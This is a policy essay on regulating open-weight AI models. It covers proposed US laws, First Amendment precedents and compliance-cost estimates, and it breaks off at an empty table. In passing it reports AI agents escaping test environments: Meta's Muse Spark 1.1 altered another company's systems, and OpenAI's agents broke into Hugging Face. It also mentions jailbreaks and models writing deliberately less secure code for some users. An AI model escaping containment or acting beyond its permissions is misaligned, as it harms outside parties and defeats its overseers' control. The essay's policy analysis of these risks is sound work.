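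Amodei supports three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt, but he does not specify the capability threshold.

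He agrees with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition, but he disputes the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects the reverse, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wants to settle such questions with tests. Tests can measure whether a model helps an attacker but provide little evidence of how fast a country can make vaccines, so they would settle only half of this question.

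In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models while wanting to ban everything that makes them good. The accusation has some merit. Amodei himself writes that chip controls would hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law, and the best open models are among those. But slowing the development of the next Chinese model is different from forbidding the use of existing ones. Under Amodei's proposals, a hospital could keep using a model it had already downloaded.

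### The voluntary review leaves open weights out

The executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. In early August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that open-weight models from American companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't check how broad the exemption is or what reasons officials gave for it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks the exemption also covers Chinese models and attributes it partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association.

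MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the lobbyists that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he thinks they then won more than they should have. In his view, any reason the government has for checking the safety of closed models also applies to open ones, and a developer's commercial decision to publish the weights shouldn't exempt it from the check.

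His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because the testing company had misconfigured the environment. The model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption, version 1.2 would get less government scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta can switch off 1.1 and could never recall 1.2 once its weights were published.

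A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, but a reviewer can test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. MacCarthy mentions a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI who asked a Chinese open model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and got an answer, though it may not have worked. He replies to the objection that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because a closed model's provider can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account.

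Because the review is voluntary, ending the exemption might not achieve much by itself. MacCarthy calls the programme voluntary in name only, since companies know that export controls may follow if they refuse. That threat works on Meta, but Moonshot has less to fear from it, at least for weights it has already published.

### The bills in Congress

Other groups want laws to replace the voluntary arrangements. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for the states to go further. They did not distinguish between open and closed models.

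Three bills would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They announced an outline in November through a release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. It would impose civil penalties for violations and allow the government to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger".

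Opponents of licensing have more reason to worry about Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, is the least prescriptive.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety law, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block the launch of any model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control (The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026)).

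| Proposal | Power over a release | Use against an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval needed beforehand | Works before the first upload |
| SAFE AI Act | Emergency power to stop a dangerous model | Works only if officials act before the upload |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block a dangerous model | Works only if officials act before the upload |
| Anthropic's draft | Power to block a launch above a set level of harm | Works if officials can show the risk in time |

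An emergency power is hard to time for open weights. Before publication, the developer could argue that the danger is not yet immediate, and afterwards an order would come too late to recall the copies. Congress could fix this by defining the imminent publication of a model that failed its tests as an immediate danger. For open developers, the power would then work much like a licensing requirement.

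A different weakness of Anthropic's draft is that officials would have to turn a laboratory test score into a forecast of deaths or financial losses before they could act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in July for mandatory tests, although a definite level of harm would at least give developers a clear standard.

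On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many sectors (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### An antitrust safe harbour for tested releases

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes to reward developers who publish after testing, whereas a licence punishes those who publish without permission. The leading laboratories want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. They risk breaking antitrust law if they do, so they have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would protect them from liability. Under the proposal, any laboratory that used the safe harbour would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable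 schedule, once each version had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The think tank argues that Chinese models win mainly on price. Any company with servers can offer a published model, and competition among those companies pushes the price towards the cost of computing. American developers publish models only occasionally, so nobody can plan around their next release. A release schedule would make planning easier and allow evaluation early enough to prevent harm.

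But the schedule would have to be short. In December the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the closed frontier in general ability. If an American laboratory waited six months before publishing, developers who wanted the strongest open model would still download the Chinese one. If it waited two months, it would be giving away a product it was still trying to sell. Laboratories might decide that the antitrust protection was not worth the lost sales.

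The schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, because a laboratory that had promised customers a release in March would want its model to pass by then. The proposal should let a laboratory postpone a release indefinitely after a failed test without losing its legal safe harbour, so that companies are not penalised for being careful.

The bargain also would not apply to developers who don't want the protection. The proposal might produce more tested open models, but a start-up that never joined the laboratories' security discussions could keep publishing untested ones.

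### Public money for American open models

The signatories of the July letter want the government to give start-ups and researchers access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. This is the least contested proposal in the dispute. It restricts nobody, and a public funder could attach conditions, such as hostile retraining before release or the removal of dangerous material from the training data.

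Heim and Koessler put the cost of a final training run of 10^26 operations at $70 million. If that is roughly right, the price is not prohibitive either, though the whole project would cost a good deal more.

The money could also go to research on safer forms of openness. Amodei sees promise in some recent work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. Earlier defences have mostly failed when determined attackers retrained the models, so a funder would be wise to pay independent teams to attack any new defence before relying on it.

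Safer American models would mainly help honest users. The Manhattan Institute cites government tests in which Chinese models were far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American ones. That difference matters to a company that lets a model read its email, but an attacker will choose whichever model works best once the safeguards are removed. Public funding is therefore a reasonable industrial policy, but it can't replace a decision about the most dangerous models.

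### Weights as speech

Any American law that requires permission to publish must satisfy the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from publishing before any judge has found the material unlawful. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

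The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s American export law treated strong encryption software much like a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an arms export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States*. The judges held that programmers use source code to express ideas. They found the licensing rules an unlawful prior restraint because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm final deadline and did not provide for review by a court.

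Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case. Officials had told him he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code on paper but would need a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government may have more room to regulate code because of what code does when a computer runs it.

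Both cases help defenders of open weights, but less than their reputation suggests. The California court withdrew the Bernstein opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before a larger panel could decide. The original panel had also stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive. Its reasoning relied on programmers reading source code, but nobody reads 2.8 trillion weights, which are closer to compiled code. However, researchers do publish weights to share results, and others learn from them by experimenting with them.

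The cases are more useful as a guide to drafting. The Bernstein panel relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film-censorship case in which the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves to ban a film, and to allow a prompt ruling by a judge. A licensing law for weights could meet similar conditions, but it would need a published standard, a deadline of a few weeks, and a requirement that the government prove the danger in court, perhaps in a closed hearing so that the evidence did not show others how to cause harm.

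By that measure, the June order on the Claude models would have been a bad template for open weights, because it was a private letter with no public standard. A definite threshold such as the one in Anthropic's draft has a better chance of surviving, though Hashim dislikes how much it restricts the government. A duty to test and report is safer still, since the developer could publish the model whatever the result, but the law then could not stop the release of a model that failed.

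### American rules and foreign models

The most practical objection to any of these laws is that the leading open models are Chinese. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights.

The effect of a restriction depends on the next-best model that remains available. In December the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by about twelve weeks, so blocking every American release would not have reduced the general ability available to an attacker. If Meta published a model two months ahead of any other open one, blocking it would delay attackers' access to that level of ability by up to two months. That delay could be worthwhile in a field such as biology, where defences are slow. A licensing law therefore makes most sense when an American developer is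 about to publish the world's strongest open model, and no American developer is in that position at present.

MacCarthy answers that American law can reach a foreign model through the companies that distribute it. Hugging Face and the large cloud companies would have to obey a ban, and ordinary firms would be as reluctant to use the model as anything else found on the dark web. He compares this with gun control, which works even though some criminals still get guns. The analogy is imperfect because guns can't be copied the way files can, but he is right that a model's size helps enforcement. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes and need 18 H100 chips just to hold it in memory. Most people would have to rent those chips, but a criminal could rent them abroad, and smaller models wouldn't face this obstacle at all.

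MacCarthy and Amodei both want an agreement with China. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy would make access to the American market depend on passing American safety tests, which would give Washington something to offer in talks that were due to begin in September. That requirement might sway a company with paying American customers, but a laboratory that gives its weights away and earns its money at home could ignore it.

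### Dependence on other countries

Restrictions would also change which countries' models developers rely on. Masnick compares open models with Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet came to run on. He expects a generation of developers to build on whichever open model is good enough, and thinks American limits would guarantee that they build on foreign ones. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, also links the question of a ban to digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

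If the United States restricted open weights, a government outside the United States and China would have two main choices for frontier models. It could rent a closed American model, which Washington had shown in June that it could switch off, or download a Chinese one. Several companies with an obvious interest in a third choice signed the July letter, including Mistral from France, SAP and Siemens from Germany, and Sakana AI from Japan.

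Downloading a Chinese model creates a milder dependence, because nobody can take back the copy. The user still depends on the developer for the next version, and China's draft export rules would let Beijing withhold it. The Manhattan Institute adds that these models come from companies subject to Chinese content rules, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. A bank can test a downloaded model for such faults but may not find them all.

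The argument from dependence is a strong objection to a broad ban but a much weaker one to a test that applies only to the most capable models. A ministry that wants to translate documents or sort tax forms doesn't need a model that can hack into a bank, and Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models. But if regulators never raised the capability threshold, the number of useful models above it would grow each year, as it would with a fixed compute threshold. Countries without their own laboratories would then find fewer strong models that they could keep.

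## Published estimates of what compliance costs

Most published estimates for testing and paperwork range from about $30,000 to $1.5 million per model or per year. That is a small sum for a company training frontier models, though the best-known percentages understate it. Hardly anyone has estimated the cost of the more expensive duties, such as protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service.

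Supporters of regulation often assume that compliance will cost little. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says in passing that it would be a "small fraction" of the cost of development. Yet his plan would eventually require security that can stop attacks by a state, and he notes that no company had come close to that level.

### The Future Society's calculation

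The most specific figures come from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, published in December 2023, just before the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The memo estimated the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model. It also recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so The Future Society had an interest in a low figure.

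The memo estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which The Future Society chose because it was the most burdensome version under consideration. The article covered both open-source and closed models. The Future Society counted only the work it thought the article would add to what companies already did: evaluation by the developer, evaluation by outsiders, and documentation together with a quality management system.

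For the developer's own evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed three legal and operations staff at €200,000 a year and two researchers at €424,906, the highest salary it found in an Anthropic job advertisement. All five would work on it for three months:

(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €424,906) × 3/12 ≈ €362,500

Each tenfold increase in training compute made this work last a third longer.

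The outside evaluators would spend ten expert-days a month at $3,000 a day and charge €30,000 in fixed fees, with help from the equivalent of one and a half of the developer's staff. A month of this comes to about €92,000. To allow for failed evaluations, The Future Society assumed a 10 per cent chance that a 10^24 model would need a second evaluation and a 90 per cent chance that a 10^26 model would. It also assumed that each evaluation of the larger model would take three months. It used a flat €360,000 for documents and quality management, adapted from the European Commission's 2021 estimates for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act.

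| Training compute | Developer's evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Assumed investment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 2.15 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | €457 million | 0.22% |
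| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

The higher percentage is for the smallest model. From the top row to the bottom, the cost of compliance rises by about 70 per cent while the assumed investment grows 33-fold, so the percentages depend far more on The Future Society's assumptions about investment than on its assumptions about compliance.

### What the memo leaves out

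Some of the memo's assumptions favor critics of regulation by raising the estimated cost. It uses San Francisco salaries, which are two or three times European ones, and it includes a separate quality management system for each model, although a company with several models needs only one.

More importantly, the memo leaves out the cost of fixing problems that evaluators find, securing the weights, and work after release, as well as sales lost while a finished model waits for its tests. The Future Society called its figure an "upper bound" on what the Act could require, but the Act as passed also makes developers of the largest models track and report serious incidents, which Article 28b did not mention.

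The memo also leaves out the cost of testing open-weight models against hostile retraining. When OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on chips. Spending that much on a similar test would roughly double the memo's total.

The Future Society also had no actual compliance bills to work from. It called its arithmetic "back-of-the-envelope" and based it on interviews and on costs in other regulated industries, such as car approval and medical devices. Its total is a reasonable guess at the cost of evaluating and documenting one closed model, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

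A second, independent guess is close to the first. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage judged that a large company would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to meet the draft code's rules for systemic-risk models. He used to work on policy at OpenAI, so he knew what such companies already did. At $330,000 each, a typical cost for AI research staff, three people would cost about $1 million a year. He assumed that the company already managed major risks sensibly, so a laboratory starting from nothing would need more.

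Brundage also found one expensive exception. The draft code set a target for the engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, equal to 75 per cent of the hours spent on the company's largest project unrelated to safety. If that project had 200 engineers, the company would need the equivalent of 150 more for testing, at about $50 million a year. He recommended scrapping the target. That target alone could have cost fifty times as much as everything else he considered, so an estimate for one draft of a rule may be useless for the next.

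### The price of a run and the price of a project

The compliance share is the cost of meeting the rules divided by the total cost of the project. The Future Society included the full purchase price of the chips in that total. For GPT-4, it assumed 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, then added networking and other equipment, the electricity for training and half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022.

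It argued that cloud companies often could not supply clusters of this size, so developers had to buy their own, and that raising the capital was the real obstacle. That fairly describes a young company's problem, but the chips still work when training ends, and their owner can use them to train the next model or serve customers. Counting their full price as the cost of one model makes the project look much more expensive than it was, and compliance much cheaper by comparison.

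*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University (2024), estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting only electricity and the value the chips lost during the run. Including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning raised the hardware cost to $90 million. Buying the hardware outright cost about $800 million, nearly twice what The Future Society assumed.

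For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, and hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent. If GPT-4 fell within those ranges, the whole project cost roughly $140 million to $190 million. The table divides The Future Society's estimate of €1.03 million for GPT-4, about $1.1 million at the memo's exchange rate, by each of these figures.

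| What counts as the cost of GPT-4 | Amount | Compliance share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $40 million | 2.8% |
| Whole project, with experiments and staff | $140–190 million | 0.6–0.8% |
| The Future Society's investment | $494 million | 0.2% |
| Buying all the hardware | $800 million | 0.1% |

The second row is the fairest comparison. Its percentage is about three times The Future Society's but still below 1 per cent, so the memo's main conclusion holds for a model of GPT-4's size.

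It holds less well for smaller projects. Heim and Koessler's rental price of $7 million for a final run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, implies about $700,000 for 10^24, which is less than The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for a model of that size. At 10^25, compliance would cost about 15 per cent as much as the rental. If experiments and staff multiply the cost of the final run by 3.5 to almost 5, as they did for GPT-4, compliance falls to between 3 and 4 per cent of the cost of the whole project, roughly ten times the memo's 0.42 per cent. A company could afford that, but the expense would probably be noticeable.

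The memo also uses the same staff costs for every developer, €41 million a year. For a 10^24 model, those costs are two thirds of the investment. A laboratory with a quarter of that payroll would have a compliance share of about 2.7 per cent, even if it bought all its chips.

### Rising budgets and a falling price at the threshold

Cottier and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, found that the cost of the final training run for the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that growth continued, the most expensive announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei had already said in April 2024 that a single run that year would cost close to $1 billion, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures are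 only loosely comparable, because developers rarely publish their budgets and each source may be counting different things.

Cottier and colleagues leave out some substantial costs, including training data and data centre buildings. Their estimates based on cloud rental prices were also about twice as high on average as those from their preferred method. When compliance costs are expressed as a share of one model's training cost, a twofold difference in the training cost estimate is therefore normal.

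If compliance costs stay roughly fixed, they become a smaller share of budgets at the frontier as those budgets grow. At a fixed compute threshold, their share rises because computing keeps getting cheaper. When the cost of renting compute for a final training run of 10^25 FLOP halves, the same compliance bill doubles as a share of that cost. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, point out that this is why California's vetoed 2024 bill also had a threshold in dollars. They put the cost of training with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023, somewhat above Heim and Koessler's $70 million.

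### Official estimates of hours

By the U.S. Commerce Department's estimate, the reporting rule it proposed in 2024 would have taken companies a combined 5,000 hours of paperwork a year (Federal Register, 2024). The department expected between zero and 15 companies to be above the rule's thresholds and gave no cost in dollars.

The estimated 5,000 hours come to about 333 for each of 15 companies, or about two months of one person's time. If only five companies were above the thresholds, each would need 1,000 hours. At $100.61 an hour, the wage that economists working for California used for lawyers, 333 hours cost about $33,500 and 1,000 hours about $100,000. Either amount is negligible compared with the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations.

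The estimate covers the time needed to fill in a survey, including reporting the results of safety tests, but not the time needed to run the tests. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was a significant underestimate. It also quotes the head of a company that enables shops to take cryptocurrency payments, who expected each company to spend $570,000 to $815,500 a year. She had no obvious experience of training frontier models, and her upper figure is 1.2 per cent of Heim and Koessler's $70 million.

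There are good reasons to doubt official estimates of compliance hours, though they aren't always too low. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 such estimates by the government's audit office. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's personal judgement, and almost nobody checked the figures once companies began filing.

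### Language models as compliance officers

Will Rinehart, who wrote that study for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, tried another method. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and estimate the hours they would need. The estimates covered the Commerce Department's rule and two sets of Californian privacy rules, one on assessing risks to personal data and one on automated decisions about consumers. The table gives the results for the first year.

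| Rule | Official hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department reporting | 333 | 1,140 and 380 | 280 |
| Californian risk assessments | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Californian automated decisions | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |

Rinehart concludes that the models consistently gave much higher cost estimates than officials did, which suggests that officials systematically underestimate. His numbers support this only in part. For the Commerce rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure and Grok's was only 14 per cent above it. Claude's was more than three times the official figure, but that figure, 333 hours per company, assumes that the rule covers 15 companies. If it covered four, the official estimate would be 1,250 hours each, more than Claude's. The evidence is stronger for the Californian rules in later years, where all three models gave higher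 estimates of continuing work than officials did. However, those rules could apply to as many as 52,000 ordinary businesses and have little to do with frontier training.

The method is weak because a language model playing a compliance officer has not done the compliance work, and Rinehart had no record of real hours to compare its answers with. He was inspired by a study that simulated 1,052 real people from long interviews with each of them. His simulated compliance officers were not based on interviews, so they could only recombine what the models had read about other regulations. A useful test would be to ask the models about an old rule for which companies have recorded their actual hours. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and describes them as a gut check, and they are not reliable enough to be used as much more than that.

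He used the method again in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), this time on the RAISE bill, New York's proposed law for frontier models. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year afterwards. A publicly shared answer from Claude, *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, has nearly the same upper limits and may be one of those he used. It lists hours for eight groups of duties, and they do not add up:

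| Period | Total stated | Sum of the items |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,100–2,800 hours | 1,900–2,600 hours |
| Each later year | 1,200–1,600 hours | 800–1,115 hours |

For later years, the items add up to less than the lowest stated total, even at their highest values. Adding up the items is a basic check for anyone using such estimates. The list also includes time to choose and assist an outside auditor but not the auditor's fee, which could easily exceed the cost of the developer's own hours.

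Even if Rinehart's highest figure of 2,810 hours is right, it does not show a heavy burden. Those hours would cost about $283,000 at the lawyers' wage, or $1.1 million at $395 an hour, the market rate he quotes for some software engineers. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so compliance would cost at most about 0.3 per cent of the training cost at the lower rate and 1.1 per cent at the higher. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* applies the method to a much broader bill and estimates $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, though it acknowledges that the answers vary widely.

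### State laws and the fees behind them

New York has since rewritten the duties whose cost Rinehart estimated. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, in terms copied from California's 2025 frontier law. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, a new requirement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* adds that large developers must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. A company that already complies in California can reuse much of the work, so adding the estimates for the two states would count some hours twice.

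There seems to be no official estimate of how many hours developers spend complying with either law. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of the state's frontier law covers the state's own costs, such as $2.5 million to plan a public computing cluster.

Regulators' fees may cost developers more than the hours their staff spend on compliance. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, fees on developers will fund the office that enforces the law. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that a frontier AI commission proposed in a ballot measure would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and that fees, assessments and penalties would generally cover this. If ten companies split an annual budget of $30 million equally, each would pay $3 million a year. That amount, which excludes the company's own testing, is about twice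 The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a 10^26 model.

European estimates are no more complete. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the EU's code of practice contains no cost estimate, only a remark that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The paper also cites an estimate by Germany's statistics office of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but that was for a high-risk system, such as hiring software, not a frontier model.

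### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

O'Keefe and Frazier, who come from opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, both argue that AI will do much of the compliance work. They expect AI agents to run safety evaluations, attack other models to find weaknesses, watch for incidents, write reports, train staff and answer regulators' letters. If agents do these things well, the cost of reaching a given level of safety should fall over time.

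Automation would not remove every compliance cost. Data centres would still need human guards, and some tests would still need people because they measure how people would misuse a model. If a law made developers hold back their best weights for six months, using an agent to finish the forms faster would not shorten the wait.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a law from taking effect until software can handle most of the compliance cheaply. In their example, a law would fine anyone who, without authorisation, exported the weights of a model that cost more than $10 million in computing and made it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect only when the Commerce Secretary found that an automated test could identify such models for no more than $10,000 each, with false alarms and misses both at 1 per cent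 or less.

The trigger would protect small developers well, since $10,000 is about a thousandth of the cost of the smallest model covered. However, officials could not easily confirm an error rate of 1 per cent. They would need many models whose effect on untrained people they already knew, and measuring that effect takes slow experiments with human volunteers. Dangerous models might also arrive before the test is ready, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, and the law would then come too late for open weights.

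The costs that automation would reduce most are also already low for the largest companies. If agents eliminated the $1.5 million that The Future Society estimates for a 10^26 model, the saving would be negligible for a company with a budget of several hundred million dollars. It would matter more to a laboratory just above a threshold, where the same work might take 3 or 4 per cent of the budget.

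### The estimates on one scale

The table gives the main estimates in dollars and as shares of $70 million, Heim and Koessler's figure for the cost of a final training run of 10^26 operations. A whole project costs several times as much, so the shares of total project cost would be lower. The first three rows use the lawyers' wage of $100.61 an hour.

| Estimate | Cost | Share of a $70 million run | How far to trust it |
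|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, if 15 companies report | $33,500 a year | 0.05% | Plausible for a survey, but officials did not show how they got it |
| Claude on the same rule | $115,000 in the first year | 0.2% | Little, without real hours to check it against |
| Highest AEI figure for New York | $283,000 in the first year | 0.4% | Little, and the law has changed |
| Brundage's three extra staff | About $1 million a year | 1.4% | Fairly well, for a company that already manages major risks |
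| The Future Society | $1.5 million per model | 2.2% | As a rough minimum for testing and documents |
| Californian commission, if ten companies share $30 million | $3 million a year | 4.3% | The tens of millions are official, but the split is invented |

Advocates and critics of regulation produced these estimates by different methods, and all of them are small compared with a frontier budget. That agreement is stronger evidence than any single estimate, but it covers only reporting, evaluation and administration, and the estimates share the same gaps. Developers know what they spend on testing, security and legal work, but they do not seem to have published figures that separate what the law requires from what they would have done anyway. Until some of them do, 0.07 per cent is too low to use for any real project, and 1 or 2 per cent is cautious enough for testing and paperwork at the frontier.

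## A costed example: three projects under three sets of rules

If a law required capability tests, an outside review and well-protected weights, compliance could cost about half the budget of a $10 million open-weight project and 1.5 per cent of a $1 billion one. Because actual compliance costs are not available, the example below combines published prices with assumptions about how much of each item a project would need.

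### The projects, the rules and the formula

The three projects cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion, including staff, experiments and the final training run but not compliance. If they split their budgets as GPT-4 did and rent compute at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, their final runs would use roughly 3–4 × 10^24, 3–4 × 10^25 and 3–4 × 10^26 FLOP. The smallest would therefore use about as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3, and the middle one about as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

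The lightest rules require only documents and reports. The second set adds capability tests and an outside review before publication. It also requires the developer to protect the weights, because a thief could publish them before the tests were finished. The strictest set keeps these requirements and replaces publication with a year of hosted access for vetted users.

compliance share = (fixed costs + costs that grow with the model + running costs) / project cost

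Every project pays the same fixed costs once and the same running costs each year. The example assumes that the remaining costs rise in proportion to the budget, because a larger model needs more computing and attracts more use.

### Where the prices come from

Staff costs are the most reliable figures in this example. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates the full cost of a technical employee at CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, at about $350,000 a year. The rates for lawyers, outside experts and paperwork come from The Future Society's memo and are converted to dollars at the memo's exchange rate.

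The number of days an outside review should take is much less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the only outside investigation took three researchers six days, which would cost $54,000 at the memo's rate of $3,000 a day. The researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. A light company audit (2024) described in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* took about 2,000 hours, though it tested no models. That is 250 working days, or $750,000 at the same rate if outsiders did all the work.

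The example assumes 60 days, close to what The Future Society expected for its largest model with repeat evaluations included. The fee comes to $212,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that other fields often question a firm's independence when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of its annual fees. An auditor would need total annual fees of $1.4 million to $2.1 million to stay below those limits, so a fairly small firm could do the work without depending on one client.

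*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the computing cost of running nine models through nine sets of agent tasks at $40,000, or about $320,000 with eight repeats. Nine models would be enough for the new one, a few hostile versions of it and several competitors for comparison. Repeats matter because an attacker may need to succeed only once. These tasks measure general ability, though, and a serious hacking test can cost more. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluation company was asked for a test based on unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

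There is no published price for protecting weights from theft, so the example uses a figure from defence contracting. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) checks whether contractors protect sensitive unclassified information. DefenseScoop, a defence news site, reported the official estimate that a small organisation at the highest level would pay $2.7 million to set up the protection and $490,000 in recurring costs, which the example treats as annual. The cost would be higher for a large laboratory and lower for one that already has good security.

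The stand-in for the cost of securing a hosted service is the cost of passing FedRAMP, the security review that American agencies require of cloud services. Security Boulevard's *GAO report details FedRAMP ATO challenges and costs* (2024) reports that 13 providers spent a total of $12.4 million on their first authorisation, averaging $954,000 each and ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. An older survey of four providers, in FedScoop's *Inside what cloud service providers spend to get FedRAMP authorized*, found a median of $2.25 million. GAO's *Cloud Security*, the government audit behind the newer figures, notes that providers used different methods and had little data on actual costs.

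Log review costs less than one might expect. The example assumes that examining a suspicious conversation costs $0.60, the average price of having an AI model check a test question for faults in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). The price of identity checks is a guess.

### The budget, item by item

"Mixed" means that the price has a source but the quantity is assumed. A "stand-in" is a sourced price from another field.

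| Item | Calculation | Cost | Type | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
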